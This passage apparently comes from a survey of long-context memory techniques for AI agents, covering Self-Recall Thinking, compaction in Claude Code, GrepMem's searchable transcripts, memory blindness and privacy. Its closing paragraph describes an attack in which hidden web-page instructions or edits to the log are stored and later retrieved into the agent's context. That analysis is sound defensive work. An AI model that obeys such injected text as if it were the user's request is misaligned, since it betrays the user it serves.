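Once the right passage is in the context, the model still has to use it. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) train a model to copy relevant earlier turns into its reasoning before it answers. In their example, a customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model copies the turns that give the customer's membership level, the price of the service and the branch that offers it, then works out the answer.

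They trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had picked out the smallest set of earlier turns needed for each answer. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct formatting, a good answer and the right choice of turns. If H is the set of turns the model recalled and H* the set it needed, the reward for recall was

2.5 × (number of turns in both sets / number in either set) − 1.25

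The model therefore loses reward both for missing a necessary turn and for copying an irrelevant one. On dialogues of 8 to 32 turns, it scored 78.4 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 75.0 for the best competing method. Instructions without training improved the accuracy of three commercial models by 1.7 to 2.7 points in the longer dialogues.

Self-Recall Thinking addresses the problem of overlooking facts rather than running out of room. It doesn't limit the size of the context, because the model can copy only from history that is already there. Missed turns accounted for 24% of its errors in 8-turn dialogues and 36% in 32-turn dialogues, so it may not work well in conversations of hundreds of turns. A system with an external store could first fetch a manageable part of the record and then apply this method to it.

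### Compaction in current products

Some products combine cutting with summarising. Claude Code does this in two stages, according to Nguyen and colleagues, who built their own version for comparison. It first clears the contents of old tool outputs, but keeps a note of each tool call and the five latest outputs word for word. If that doesn't free enough space, a model rewrites the older turns as a structured summary.

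CliffCompaction was also tested inside Claude Code, with GLM 5.3 Flash as the model and contexts that peaked at about 45,000 tokens. The agent completed 76.7% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with CliffCompaction and 71.0% with Claude Code's own compaction. Claude Code's default setting, with a 200,000-token context, scored 73.0%.

Many coding agents also save transcripts so that users can resume a session. A saved transcript makes compaction reversible only if the model can search it. GrepMem adds little more than a searchable transcript to ordinary summarising, so developers could add it to existing products fairly easily. Each fetched passage would go at the end of the context, which preserves the prompt-caching discount.

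### Knowing when to look

Memory blindness, the problem of not knowing that a fact is in storage, affects these systems too. Memex's list of labels guards against this problem for the items Memex has saved. GrepMem's summaries include only a general note that the full history is searchable, which may not prompt a search for a forgotten allergy.

A good summary can make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that when a summary is mostly right, the model treats it as complete and doesn't check the original. An obvious gap would prompt it to check.

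Behnam and colleagues tested whether a model could tell, from a message and the three before it, when a reply needed older information. The model identified 6 of the 40 messages where it did and wrongly flagged 40 others. Searching on every turn would avoid missed cases, but it could also retrieve messages the reply doesn't need. When the researchers gave models ten such messages, the models brought up the past anyway in 61% of cases. Labelling messages as "retrieved memories" made models use them 10 to 14 percentage points more often.

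These results strengthen the case for always keeping allergies and standing instructions in the context. Prices, dates and old plans can stay in the record until the user mentions something related to them.

### Privacy and tampering

A full record also keeps things that a summary might drop. Yang and colleagues warn that complete histories can contain sensitive information and recommend limiting who can read them and how long the system keeps them. The people in *RealCompanion* talked about their health, families and worries. Behnam and colleagues removed identifying details but caution that doing so doesn't eliminate all signs of who wrote a text.

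Deleting information is harder too. If a user asks GrepMem to forget a diagnosis, the developer has to remove it from the original message, any replies that repeat it and every summary in the log. An append-only log is not designed for this, so the software needs a separate way to delete entries.

Someone who can edit the record can also change what the model later treats as the user's own words. GrepMem writes to its file in an append-only way, but that doesn't by itself stop another program from altering the file. An attacker may not need access to the file at all. If an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, the log will store them, and a later search could bring them back into the context. GrepMem labels each search result with its source, which could help a model distinguish a web page from a user's request, but Yang and colleagues did not test GrepMem against such attacks.
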